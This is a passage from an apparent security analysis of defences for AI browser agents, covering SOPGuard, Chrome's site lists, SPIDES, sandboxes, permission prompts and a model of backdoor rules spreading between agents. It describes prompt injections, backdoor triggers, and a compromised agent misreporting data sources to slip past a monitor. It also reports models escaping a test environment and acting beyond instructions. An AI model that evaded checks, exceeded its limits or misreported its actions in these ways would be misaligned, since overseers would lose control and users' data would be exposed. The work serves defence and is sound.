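A simpler version would label every new piece of data with the origins of all pages the agent had visited. This would need no judgement from a model, but the list of dishes would then trigger a warning just because the agent had looked at the bank account earlier. Wang and colleagues tested how well models could choose the right origins by comparing the models' labels with those of human annotators. They divided the number of origins in both sets by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955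 with data from up to ten sites. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored lower, so a weak model may not run SOPGuard reliably.

With SOPGuard added, BrowserOS had no violations on the benchmark, with or without an attacker. On four tests of ordinary usefulness, the largest drop in an average score was 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no difference was statistically significant. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. SOPGuard also makes the browser more expensive to run, because step 3 makes extra calls to the model.

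The zero figure counts paused actions as prevented, but a user could still approve a harmful one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people did not reliably notice or act on security warnings. SOPGuard checks text that the agent types or fills in, but Trail of Bits leaked data through addresses that the agent opened, so a complete version would also have to check those addresses.

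### Chrome's limits on an agent's sites

Google instead limits the sites an agent in Chrome can use for each task. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists. The agent may read sites on the read-only list, and may also click and type on sites on the read-writable list. A separate component decides which sites are relevant to the task, and it receives no web content that could mislead it. If a frame comes from a site on neither list, Chrome doesn't pass its content to the model. Chrome also restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, which should block many leaks of the kind Trail of Bits demonstrated.

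For the lunch order, the bank could be on the read-only list and the restaurant on the read-writable one. The agent could not then send the bank balance to an unrelated site, but it could still send it to the restaurant. Chrome's lists limit where data can go, but they do not check each transfer between the listed sites.

Google had built only part of this design when Parker described it, and the first version tracked only the read-writable list. That may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, some weeks later, that Gemini in Chrome read frames from other sites. They also noted that Google had not explained how Chrome decides which sites are relevant. In April, Bawa (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* that the team was adjusting the defences in response to real use. In August, Berschadski (2026) restated the principle in *Future Mode Part 2* but did not mention the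 separate read-only list. None of these accounts includes test results, so there is no published figure to compare with SOPGuard's.

### Transfers that the rule misjudges

In October 2026, Zverev, Kim and colleagues, from Microsoft and two European research institutes, challenged the idea of restoring the same-origin policy for agents. They argue in *SPIDES* (2026) that the policy blocks transfers users want and allows harmful ones, and they give an example of each.

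In one test, a user asks an agent to check a discount on one website against the regular price on another. The agent has to carry the product's name between the sites, which is harmless, but SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs. In another, a private message on a social network contains an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Everything happens on one site, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the agent published the address in all 25 runs. Trail of Bits had shown a similar problem on Instagram, where a malicious message got an agent to collect contact names or parts of other messages.

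Zverev and colleagues' alternative, SPIDES, uses information-flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy and blocks actions that would unsafely mix data with different labels. Each part of a page has an integrity label *I*, either trusted or untrusted, and a set of permitted readers *R*, which can include the user and particular websites. On a shop's page, the product description might be trusted and public, a customer's review untrusted and public, and a saved card number trusted but readable only by the user and the shop.

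The labels come from website operators, so no program has to decide whether a passage looks like an instruction. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the parts of their pages. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public.

The harness also keeps a label for the agent's context, which starts as trusted and public. If the agent reads something untrusted, the whole context becomes untrusted. If it reads something with readers *R*, the context's own set of readers shrinks:

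$$
R_{\text{ctx}} \leftarrow R_{\text{ctx}} \cap R.
$$

The label can only become stricter as the task continues. To avoid tightening it unnecessarily, SPIDES shows the agent a placeholder instead of untrusted or private content. The agent can pass the placeholder to a second model that reads the content but has no tools, or it can read the content itself, which makes the label stricter.

Before each action, the harness checks two conditions. The trusted-action condition holds if there is nothing untrusted in the context or in the data the agent is about to use. The permitted-flow condition holds if the destination *o* is a permitted reader of everything involved, where *R*<sub>arg</sub> is the set of readers allowed for any placeholders in the action:

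$$
o \in R_{\text{arg}} \cap R_{\text{ctx}}.
$$

SPIDES requires the trusted-action condition for clicking or submitting something on a trusted site, because the user may have an account there. Typing without submitting, and most actions on untrusted sites, require only one of the two conditions. If an action fails the check, SPIDES asks the user.

These rules handle both examples better than SOPGuard does. SPIDES does not restrict the product's name merely because it moves between sites, and the price check needed no approval in 21 of 25 runs. An agent that read the malicious message could still type the recovery address into the profile, since both are on the same site, but it could not click the button to save the change, because the message is untrusted. SPIDES stopped the disclosure in all 25 runs.

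### SPIDES and SOPGuard on the same test

Zverev and colleagues compared the two systems on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites they built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To avoid depending on how well each model resisted injections, the test harness replaced a model's next actions with the attacker's whenever an injected instruction reached a model with access to tools. The table combines the published results for different types of task and attack.

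| Model | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: SOPGuard | Attacks that succeeded: SPIDES | Tasks completed: SOPGuard | Tasks completed: SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 58% | 0% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95% | 58% | 0% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57% | 53% | 0% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 66% | 0% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 73% | 0% | 90% | 82% |

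SOPGuard's results here are consistent with its perfect score on SOPBench, which contains only transfers between sites. In MicroNet, 26 of the 56 attacks stay within one site, and half aim to make the agent do something harmful, such as place an order, rather than disclose data. SOPGuard was not designed to stop most of these. The comparison shows how much a defence misses if it checks only transfers between sites.

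SPIDES completed fewer tasks than SOPGuard with three of the models. It did better with the two Claude Opus models, partly because their provider's safety filters refused some tasks that involved passwords, which SPIDES hid from the main model. SPIDES also cost about twice as much as an undefended agent, at $0.37 to $1.42 per task compared with $0.17 to $0.66.

SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 times for SOPGuard. The team also tested a version of SOPGuard with enough added approval requests to match the protection SPIDES gave. SPIDES completed more tasks than this version with up to eight approvals allowed. Both comparisons assume a user who always recognises a harmful request.

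The most uncertain assumption is that website operators will label their pages correctly. Zverev and colleagues labelled every part of MicroNet themselves. They compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do. But a missing or wrong label could leave private data unprotected, and a site's operator has less to gain from labels than the agent's owner does.

### What still holds if the agent is compromised

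None of these tests included a backdoored model or a dormant rule. With Chrome, Claude and Comet, Roesner and Kohlbrenner had the means to move data, but their main obstacle was the lack of a working injection. A compromised agent would remove that obstacle, because a trigger could be enough to activate a rule already hidden in the agent. How much protection remains depends on which parts of a defence run outside the compromised agent.

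The rule that Trail of Bits proposes would work well against compromised agents, because ordinary software can keep the list of origins, and the list is the same whether a page contains an instruction, a trigger or neither. The rule would not restrict an agent whose chat has no origins yet, such as one activated by a trigger in the user's own request.

Chrome's lists should also remain effective if the component that controls them is sound. Before Chrome adds a new site, a separate model checks its relevance. Google built a model closely related to this checker from Gemini, so a backdoor in Gemini's weights could be in both the agent and the checker. But the checker does not read the page, so a trigger there that activates the agent would normally leave the checker's *T* at 0 in the conditional policy. A trigger in the user's request could affect both.

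SOPGuard is more vulnerable because in step 3 the agent identifies the sources of its own data. A compromised agent could omit the bank when it reports how it arrived at a figure, and SOPGuard would then not warn the user. Wang and colleagues tried to cause this error with text on a web page, which barely increased the number of violations. But the text had to make a clean model both disclose the data and misreport its source, and an attacker who trains a backdoor into the model could train it to do both. An owner could reduce this risk by having a separate model from another developer label the sources. The simpler version of SOPGuard, which attaches the origin of every page visited, would not rely on the model's judgement but would produce many more warnings.

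SPIDES covers one important case almost exactly, that of a backdoored agent that has just read a trigger on a stranger's page. Zverev and colleagues trust the model at the start but assume that an attacker controls its output once it has read untrusted content, so the harness would apply the same limits to a backdoored agent. The agent would often not see the trigger at all, because SPIDES would have hidden the page. There is some experimental support for this, since SPIDES blocked six MicroNet attacks that used misleading data without any instruction. An earlier system called UCM, which also hides untrusted content but lets the second model return short answers, failed against 43% to 63% of them.

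The protection is much weaker if the trigger is in content that SPIDES treats as trusted. Hu and colleagues' most effective backdoor responded to a trigger in the user's own request. The context would then remain trusted, so the trusted-action condition would hold and SPIDES would let the agent send private data to any site, on the assumption that no attacker had influenced the decision. Requiring the permitted-flow condition as well would close this gap, but users would have to approve more of the transfers they had asked for. A dormant rule in memory raises the same problem if the harness loads old notes as trusted. To prevent this, each note would have to keep the label of the page it came from, but some browsers' memories seem to lose that information.

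Breaking into a trusted site, such as the bank in the VOHO campaign, would have a similar effect because the attacker could label the planted content as trusted.

A rule about transfers between sites does little when the harm stays on one site, as with the lemon cake. The agent reads a restaurant's menu and orders from the same site, so SOPGuard would find matching origins, and both Chrome's lists and the Trail of Bits rule would permit the order. SPIDES could stop the order if the trigger were in a customer's review on a restaurant site that the office trusts, because it would either hide the review or require approval for the order after the agent had read it. If the trigger were in the restaurant's own description of a dish, SPIDES would treat the description as trusted and allow the order.

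## Which other browser defences carried over?

Of five other browser defences, only sandboxing still works well when an agent is already compromised. Automatic updates and permission prompts partly help. Blocklists of dangerous sites and filters that remove active or hidden content do little against a trigger in ordinary text on a legitimate site.

A browser defence counts as carried over if developers have deployed it for agents, it has reduced harm in published tests, and it still works when the agent is compromised. It counts as partly carried over if it meets these conditions only for some products or attacks, and as not carried over if it fails any condition outright.

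Nearly all the published tests used clean agents facing prompt injection, so how well a defence copes with a compromised agent has to be judged mainly from how it works. One way to do this is to break down the probability of harm, *h*:

$$
h = r \times a \times (1 - b).
$$

Here *r* is the probability that the harmful content reaches the model, *a* is the probability that the agent then attempts the attacker's action, and *b* is the share of attempts that a defence blocks. Blocklists and content removal lower *r*, model updates lower *a*, and sandboxes and permission prompts raise *b*. In the web experiments with backdoored agents, *a* was often above 90%. An owner who doesn't know about a backdoor can do little to lower *a*, and has to rely on lowering *r* and raising *b*.

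### Sandboxing

Browsers run a website's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can reach. Chrome also isolates websites from each other. In the July 2024 attack from a Mongolian government website, Lecigne found that this isolation forced the attackers to combine two flaws. One let them take over the part of the browser that displays pages, and the other let them escape the sandbox. On iPhones, a single flaw had been enough to steal login cookies. Sandboxing made the attack on Chrome harder but did not stop it.

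For an agent, the sandbox has to surround the agent itself, because a page's text enters the model's context without breaking out of anything. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three restrictions on coding agents as mandatory:

- no network connections to arbitrary sites;
- no writing to files outside the working folder;
- no changes to the agent's configuration files.

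The restriction on configuration files also stops a page from using the agent to store a dormant rule there. NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because the agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control other programs that the command launches.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes attacks on four agents, with up to three attempts at each attack. It concludes that a correctly implemented sandbox can block all the attacks in the sandbox's category. OpenClaw, an open-source agent with no sandbox by default, was vulnerable to all of them. Small mistakes in two other agents' sandboxes let the researchers tamper with IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt.

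NVIDIA's security testers reached a similar conclusion after attacking agents for six months. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that strict network limits forced them to do everything through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable. They could still extract credentials through the chat when the credentials were inside the sandbox with the agent. NVIDIA published no success rates for these tests.

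Taking a tool away from an agent has a similar effect. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested a pair of agents in which the first read incoming emails but had no tool for sending any, and the second acted on the first one's summary. Of 22,899 attacks on a single agent, 649 had succeeded. Two of those 649 succeeded against the pair, and none did once the first agent also had to pass on its summary in fixed fields. The researchers had chosen these attacks because they beat a single agent, so an attacker who knew about the pair might do better. If both agents ran on the same backdoored model, a trigger that survived in the summary could also activate the second agent.

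Rules on an agent's tool use are a looser kind of sandbox. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supply false data instead of instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an agent running on GPT-5.2, which almost always resisted injected instructions. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, cut that rate to 22.2%, but it blocked an attack only when the policy covered the detail the attacker had falsified.

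After their attack on the coding agent Cursor, NVIDIA's researchers advised designers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and that the attacker will then control the model's output and everything the agent does as a result. They consider it safest to restrict the agent to fixed workflows. If it has to work without supervision, they recommend running it in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) with limited access to the network and to company data. A later NVIDIA design, *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories*, gives each user such a machine, blocks network connections by default and requires human approval for any action that changes something.

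This advice also applies to compromised agents, because a trigger gives the attacker control over the output, as a successful injection does. The operating system enforces the same limits in both cases.

But a sandbox protects only what is outside it. According to *Mind the Web* (2025), agents built as browser extensions automatically inherit the user's logged-in sessions, so a compromised one could misuse those accounts without escaping a sandbox. A sandbox also wouldn't stop the lunch agent from ordering an extra cake on a site it was allowed to use. A highly capable agent may also break out, as OpenAI's models did from their test environment in July 2026. NVIDIA recommends virtual machines partly because many lighter sandboxes share the core of the computer's operating system, which code inside them can attack.

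Some agents still have no sandbox. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented containment for Perplexity's Comet browser beyond measures against prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that sandboxes also take work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. But a properly configured sandbox meets all three conditions, so sandboxing has carried over.

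### Automatic updates

Updates were a strong defence against many watering holes. The exploits in the Mongolian campaign, for example, worked only on devices that had not been updated. Updates helped less against zero-days, such as the one on the Council on Foreign Relations website, because no patch existed yet.

Browser agents need the same updates, because most of them run on an ordinary browser. Trail of Bits warns that many use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker could then combine a prompt injection with a conventional exploit and take over the whole browser. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight browser agents in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. In September 2025, one of them, Director, was running a version of Chromium that was 16 major releases out of date and had 340 publicly reported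 vulnerabilities. Director had a current version by November.

The model needs updates too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to find weaknesses in its browser agent by writing prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model tries it in a simulator, which returns a record of how the browser agent would reason and act. The attacking model uses that record to revise the injection, and may repeat the process several times. OpenAI then trains the browser agent to resist the attacks that worked and sends the new version to all Atlas users.

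OpenAI gave no success rates from before and after the update. A few weeks later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas in Agent Mode still followed simple instructions on a page, which suggests that much remained to be done.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* compares two models on a set of attacks from professional testers. Attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against the newer Claude Opus 5. Neither figure includes the effect of the product's other safeguards. These are the company's own tests, but they are good evidence that a model update can greatly reduce *a* for prompt injection.

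A software patch changes the faulty code, so an exploit that depends on that fault should stop working. Further training makes a model less likely to obey an injection, but a reworded one may still succeed. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Perplexity tried to fix injection flaws that researchers at the browser company Brave had found in Comet, but Willison, a software blogger, reports that attackers' methods later got past the fixes.

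A backdoor is even harder to repair. Developers can patch a browser flaw once someone reports it, but they may not know that a backdoor exists. The attacks they train against probably don't contain its trigger, and the backdoors in earlier experiments usually survived ordinary training on clean data. Replacing the model removes the backdoor only if the new model wasn't built from the old one or from the same contaminated data, and it doesn't remove a dormant rule.

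Some agents would not get even that replacement automatically, because a company that runs its own altered copy of an open model has to find and install a new one itself. Updates can also spread a compromise, as in July 2025, when an official update to Amazon's coding assistant distributed a destructive instruction. Automatic updates have therefore carried over only in part. They protect the browser and make the model more resistant to injection, but they may not remove a hidden rule.

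### Blocklists of dangerous sites

Google's Safe Browsing list contains known phishing and malware sites, and Chrome warns people before they open one. After discovering the Mongolian campaign, Google added the affected websites and the attackers' domains to the list. The list could not have protected anyone from these sites before someone reported them. The attackers used one of these domains in November 2023 and again in July 2024, so they evidently did not expect a blocklist to have caught it.

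Blocking a legitimate site that has been hacked also shuts out its ordinary visitors. One of the Mongolian sites belonged to the foreign ministry, and many people had good reason to visit it. Blocking the separate server that delivered the exploit was more practical. Activation content has no such server to block, and few visitors would report the page.

Developers have adapted blocklists for agents. According to Parker, Safe Browsing still scans for conventional scams while Chrome's agent works. Chrome also has a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, that the agent can't open until the user confirms. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic barred Claude for Chrome from some categories of site altogether, including financial services. Restricting access to sensitive sites limits the damage an agent can do after a trigger activates it, wherever it found the trigger.

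eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that the pilot's safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. Those safeguards included user confirmations as well as blocked sites, so the figures don't show how much the blocklist contributed.

Ukani and colleagues tested how eight agents responded to a harmless page that Google keeps on the Safe Browsing list for testing. They also sent the agents to a site with a self-signed certificate, meaning no recognised authority had confirmed its identity.

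| Browser agent | Warning about the listed page | Response to the self-signed certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Yes | Asked the user |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Refused to visit |
| ChatGPT Agent | No | Did not load the site |
| Perplexity Comet | No | Refused to visit |
| Amazon Nova Act | No | Refused to visit |
| Google Project Mariner | No | Asked the user |
| Director | No | Visited, with no warning |
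| Browser Use | No | Visited, despite a warning |

Only the two Claude products warned about the listed page, and in both cases the warning came from the underlying browser. In a variant of the test, ChatGPT Agent declined to click a link to the page, but the other seven agents clicked it. These products may have changed since late 2025.

When Browser Use ran on a Claude Sonnet model, the model saw the certificate warning and clicked past it to finish the task. A compromised agent could do the same with a blocklist warning. If the browser always refused to open listed sites, the agent could not override the block.

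Even then, the blocklist would have to include the specific harmful page. Activation content could be on a newspaper's site or a public forum, and blocking the whole site would keep the agent from its many harmless pages. Also, no one has published a measurement of how much a blocklist alone reduces harm to agents. Blocklists have therefore not carried over as a defence against activation content.

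### Permission prompts

Permission prompts did not stop watering-hole exploits, which ran without the visitor's permission. The fake security checks of 2025 even depended on prompts, because the attackers needed visitors to approve a new device.

Permission prompts have a larger role in agents than in ordinary browsers. Chrome's agent asks the user before it signs in with a saved password, and is designed to ask before it makes a purchase or sends a message. ChatGPT Agent also asks before sensitive operations, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that Comet continues without asking once it has started. NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval for every exception to a sandbox's limits, because an attacker could exploit a saved approval.

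There is strong evidence that people approve these requests without reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at first accepted 93% of its permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most of the requests were probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they looked closely.

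Anthropic then tested people's attention. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Still, the drop in rejections during a session fits what *Building Browser Agents* (2025) calls "permission overload", in which users get into the habit of approving requests.

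Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved certain commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

An agent may also answer prompts meant for a person, but these prompts are useful only if they reach the person and the agent can't answer them. Ukani and colleagues found that Browser Use always accepted websites' requests to send notifications. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes injected text that makes browser agents authorise access that wasn't part of their task. Even a click that appears to come from the user may not show consent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Claude for Chrome accepted clicks forged by another browser extension.

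Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, gives the decision to a separate classifier. It blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that the tester had approved, and missed only six that the tester caught. Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, but the gap is too large to doubt for that reason alone.

The evidence from real sessions is less certain. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, which could explain part of the difference.

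The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the pages the agent reads or the agent's explanations. A page therefore can't influence it directly, and a compromised agent can't argue that a harmful action is safe. Anthropic's engineers list a misaligned model among the threats they considered, and point out that blocking an action works whatever caused it. But the classifier is a Claude model, so like Chrome's checker it might share a backdoor with the agent. A trigger that the agent copied into a tool call could then reach it.

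In an early test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In those misses, it usually detected the danger but incorrectly treated the user as having agreed to it. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

Prompt injection tests are limited evidence of how much an automatic check would help with a compromised agent, because a model's resistance to injection would not stop it from following its own hidden rule. Trajectory Labs, an outside company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts against each model, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so the models resisted almost all the attacks on their own.

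The same company's results for OpenAI's Codex are more informative. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access, and 5.83% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If a triggered backdoor made the agent attempt the attacker's action 95% of the time, and the reviewer stopped the same share, about 29% of attacks would still succeed. The reviewer might stop a different share of backdoor attacks, and OpenAI released a new version of it soon after the test.

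Automatic checks also protect browser agents. In Claude in Chrome, adding the action classifier and a screen for injected instructions reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 3.8% to zero. With the same safeguards, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor caught every malicious call from agents that really had backdoors, but all those calls contained the same command.

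Permission prompts have partly carried over. Asking a person for approval offers little protection if the requests are frequent, but an automatic check stops many harmful actions and can work even when the agent is compromised.

### Removing active or hidden content

Removing or restricting active content (anything on a page that runs, such as a script) worked well against some watering holes. Apple's Lockdown Mode, for example, turns off some of the iPhone's more complex web features. Lecigne reports that it protected users from the exploit in the Mongolian campaign even if they had not updated their phones.

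Blocking advertising and tracking scripts might have helped against the hijacked Plerdy analytics service in 2026. Ukani and colleagues found that Comet blocked all the analytics scripts on a test page, but it would have stopped Plerdy's only if that script was on its blocklist.

Giving an agent only the text of a page removes the active content, which protects the agent's computer from exploits in scripts, but the text can still influence the agent. *Mind the Web* points out that an attacker can write an instruction as plain text in a user comment, where ordinary browser protections have no malicious code to find.

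Developers therefore also try to remove or flag suspicious text. Besides withholding unrelated frames, Chrome checks each page for injections while the agent works and blocks actions based on content it flags as an attack. Google has not published success rates for either measure. Anthropic uses probes that scan tool call results and warn Claude about likely injections without removing them.

A filter can apparently work well on a narrow group of known attacks and barely affect a wider one. In Anthropic's 2025 pilot, new safeguards reduced the success rate of one group of browser-specific attacks, such as those hidden in form fields, from 35.7% to zero. On the stronger attacks in its later evaluation, the probes available in November 2025 lowered the success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

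Removing text that human visitors can't see would eliminate most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, since 87% were invisible. The filter would have to run before the page was converted to plain text, because hidden text can't be distinguished from visible text afterwards.

None of this helps if the trigger is in visible, ordinary text. The closest published test is the false-data test, which also gave filters no instruction to find. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a guardrail model, detected 326 of 935 injected instructions but none of the 108 pieces of false data. The false-data attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time with the filter and 49.1% without it. A harmless-looking trigger would probably be at least as hard to detect, because the text around it can be entirely true.

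A stricter filter would soon remove the content the agent needs to read. If the trigger were an ordinary feature of a restaurant's menu, the filter would have to delete part of the menu, with no way to identify which part.

Brave's researchers have instead suggested that the browser should clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's content and always treat that content as untrusted. Willison objects that the model still receives both as one stream of text, and that nobody has shown a convincing way to make it distinguish them. Even a model that could do so might still act on a trigger. Keeping the page away from the main model altogether, as SPIDES does, is more promising, though this is information-flow control rather than filtering.

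Content removal has not carried over, because an attacker can avoid it by using a trigger that looks like ordinary text. It still protects the browser from malicious code and catches some injections.

### The five verdicts

| Defence | Deployed for agents? | Measured effect | If the agent is already compromised | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | Yes, but some agents have none | Blocked all related attacks when correctly implemented | Still limits what the agent can reach | Carried over |
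| Automatic updates | Yes, though some browsers lag behind | A newer Claude model cut attack success from 17.6% to 3.8% | May leave a backdoor in place and does not clean the agent's memory | In part |
| Blocklists of dangerous sites | Two of eight agents showed a warning in 2025 | No published figure for blocklists alone | Can block a listed site, but the planted page is unlikely to be on the list | Not carried over |
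| Permission prompts | Yes, increasingly with automatic checks | People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and an automatic check caught 89% | An automatic check can still block the action, but people often approve it | In part |
| Removal of active or hidden content | Yes, in some products | From 35.7% to zero on one narrow group of attacks, but no benefit against false data | Cannot remove a trigger it does not recognise in ordinary text | Not carried over |

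## Which combination of defences closes every route?

An organisation can stop a hidden rule from damaging many systems without finding the rule. The most dependable controls are a permission check that the agents can't change and backups that they can't reach. In Matsuoka's model, either would be enough if it worked perfectly. Neither will work perfectly in practice, so an organisation should use both and also limit how its agents pass content to one another.

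### Six conditions and three routes

Matsuoka calls the scenario Order 66, after an order in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. The order can be public because it works only on soldiers with the implant. The AI version depends on six conditions. The table illustrates them with an invented company whose agents maintain its software.

| Symbol | Condition | Example |
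|---|---|---|
| *I* | A hidden rule is present | An add-on contains a rule to delete files |
| *D* | The rule survives until something activates it | Restarting the agent leaves the add-on in place |
| *T* | A trigger activates the rule | The agent reads a page that contains the trigger |
| *A* | The agent has the authority to act | Its account can delete files |
| *W* | A valuable target is within reach | The account covers the company's main files |
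| *U* | Detection, containment and recovery fail | The agent can delete the backups too |

For damage at scale, the rule and its trigger must also reach many agents. Matsuoka describes three routes:

- A popular model or add-on carries the rule to many agents (*R*<sub>I</sub>), and a widely delivered trigger activates it (*R*<sub>T</sub>).
- Many clean agents pick up the rule later, for example from a shared memory (*R*<sub>S</sub>), and a widely delivered trigger activates it (*R*<sub>T</sub>).
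- Compromised agents pass the rule or the trigger on to other agents (*R*<sub>P</sub>).

A planted page can supply *T* for any compromised agent that reads it. It supplies *R*<sub>T</sub> only if enough of them do. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the whole model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
C &= I \land D \land T \land A \land W \land U,\\
\Omega &= C \land \bigl[(R_I \land R_T) \lor (R_S \land R_T) \lor R_P\bigr].
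\end{aligned}
$$

*C* is the core that every route shares, and Ω is damage at scale. Every symbol is either true or false.

### What a defender has to block

A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if leaving out any member would reopen a route. Matsuoka's model has eight minimal cut sets, six of which contain a single core condition.

| Minimal cut set | What the defender blocks |
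|---|---|
| Any one of *I*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *W* or *U* | That core condition |
| *R*<sub>T</sub> and *R*<sub>P</sub> | Wide delivery of triggers, and spread between agents |
| *R*<sub>I</sub>, *R*<sub>S</sub> and *R*<sub>P</sub> | Shared releases that carry the rule, later seeding, and spread between agents |

Every route includes the whole core, so blocking any part of the core closes them all. Outside the core, blocking *R*<sub>T</sub> closes the two routes that need a widely delivered trigger, but doesn't stop spread between agents. A defender who can't block *R*<sub>T</sub> has to stop the rule from reaching many agents, which means blocking *R*<sub>I</sub>, *R*<sub>S</sub> and *R*<sub>P</sub>.

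The result for the core conditions is true by construction, because Matsuoka included all six in every route. It is harder to determine which of them a defender can remove. To remove *I* or *T* with certainty, a defender would need proof that no agent has a hidden rule or that no trigger can arrive, and existing detectors can't provide it.

Removing *D* is also difficult, because agents need to update their own memories. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) tested operating-system controls on an agent's memory file. Three controls blocked all six tested ways of altering the file, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

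*A*, *W* and *U* are more practical targets. Ordinary software can block an agent's request to delete a folder regardless of why the agent made it, and a backup can be useful whatever caused the loss. Matsuoka therefore favours these controls over attempts to prove that a model is trustworthy.

### Why blocking planted pages is not enough

Even if the company could keep every planted page away from its agents, one agent could still receive a rule and its trigger by email, then pass them to other agents in messages or shared files.

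Matsuoka describes an experiment called AgentWorm in which a single message made an agent save a malicious instruction in its startup settings and send it to other agents. The full sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. Filtering commands could stop the harmful action, but some protected agents still passed the instruction on, so an agent with few permissions can endanger one with more.

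Sandboxing broke the chain in every configuration tested. The AgentWorm paper also examined 82 public configurations of the same agent software, and none had the sandbox turned on.

To show when such an infection would grow, Matsuoka uses two invented groups of agents. Networked agents can write to shared storage or send messages, while more isolated agents only use some of what the networked ones produce. The matrix gives the average number of new agents that one compromised agent compromises before someone removes it:

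$$
B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40\\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The top row is for a compromised networked agent, which on average compromises 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. The bottom row gives the corresponding figures for a compromised isolated agent. The infection would die out within either group alone, because each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other agent in its own group (0.75 for networked agents and 0.45 for isolated ones). But the two groups reinfect each other, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1.092, so in the long run the infection grows by about 9% each round.

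If *a* and *d* are the rates within each group, both below 1, and *b* and *c* are the rates between them, the infection grows when

$$
bc > (1-a)(1-d).
$$

Here the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.1375. Reducing *b* from 0.40 to below 0.25 would make the infection shrink, even with the other rates unchanged. A company could try to do this by checking what its isolated agents import from the networked ones. Nobody has measured these rates in real deployments, so the example shows only that testing each group separately can miss the danger.

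### Four deployments

Matsuoka applies the model to four ways of deploying an agent.

| Deployment | Setup | Conditions blocked | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No tools, passwords, network access or lasting memory | *A* and *W* | Misleading text, or a leak that a user passes on |
| Isolated tool agent | A sandboxed folder, fixed startup settings and a saved snapshot, with no outgoing connections or messages to other agents | *R*<sub>T</sub> and *R*<sub>P</sub>, with *U* limited by the snapshot | Damage to the folder until the owner restores it |
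| Networked agents with shared memory | Broad tools, editable add-ons and common passwords, with no independent backups | None | Damage across the network, and reinfection after repairs |
| The same network, hardened | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, filtered messages, minimal permissions, unalterable backups and external logs | At least two on every route | Misbehaviour by individual agents |

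The chat-only model can have a backdoor and respond to its trigger, but it can't delete anything. The isolated agent can delete files, though only in a folder its owner can restore.

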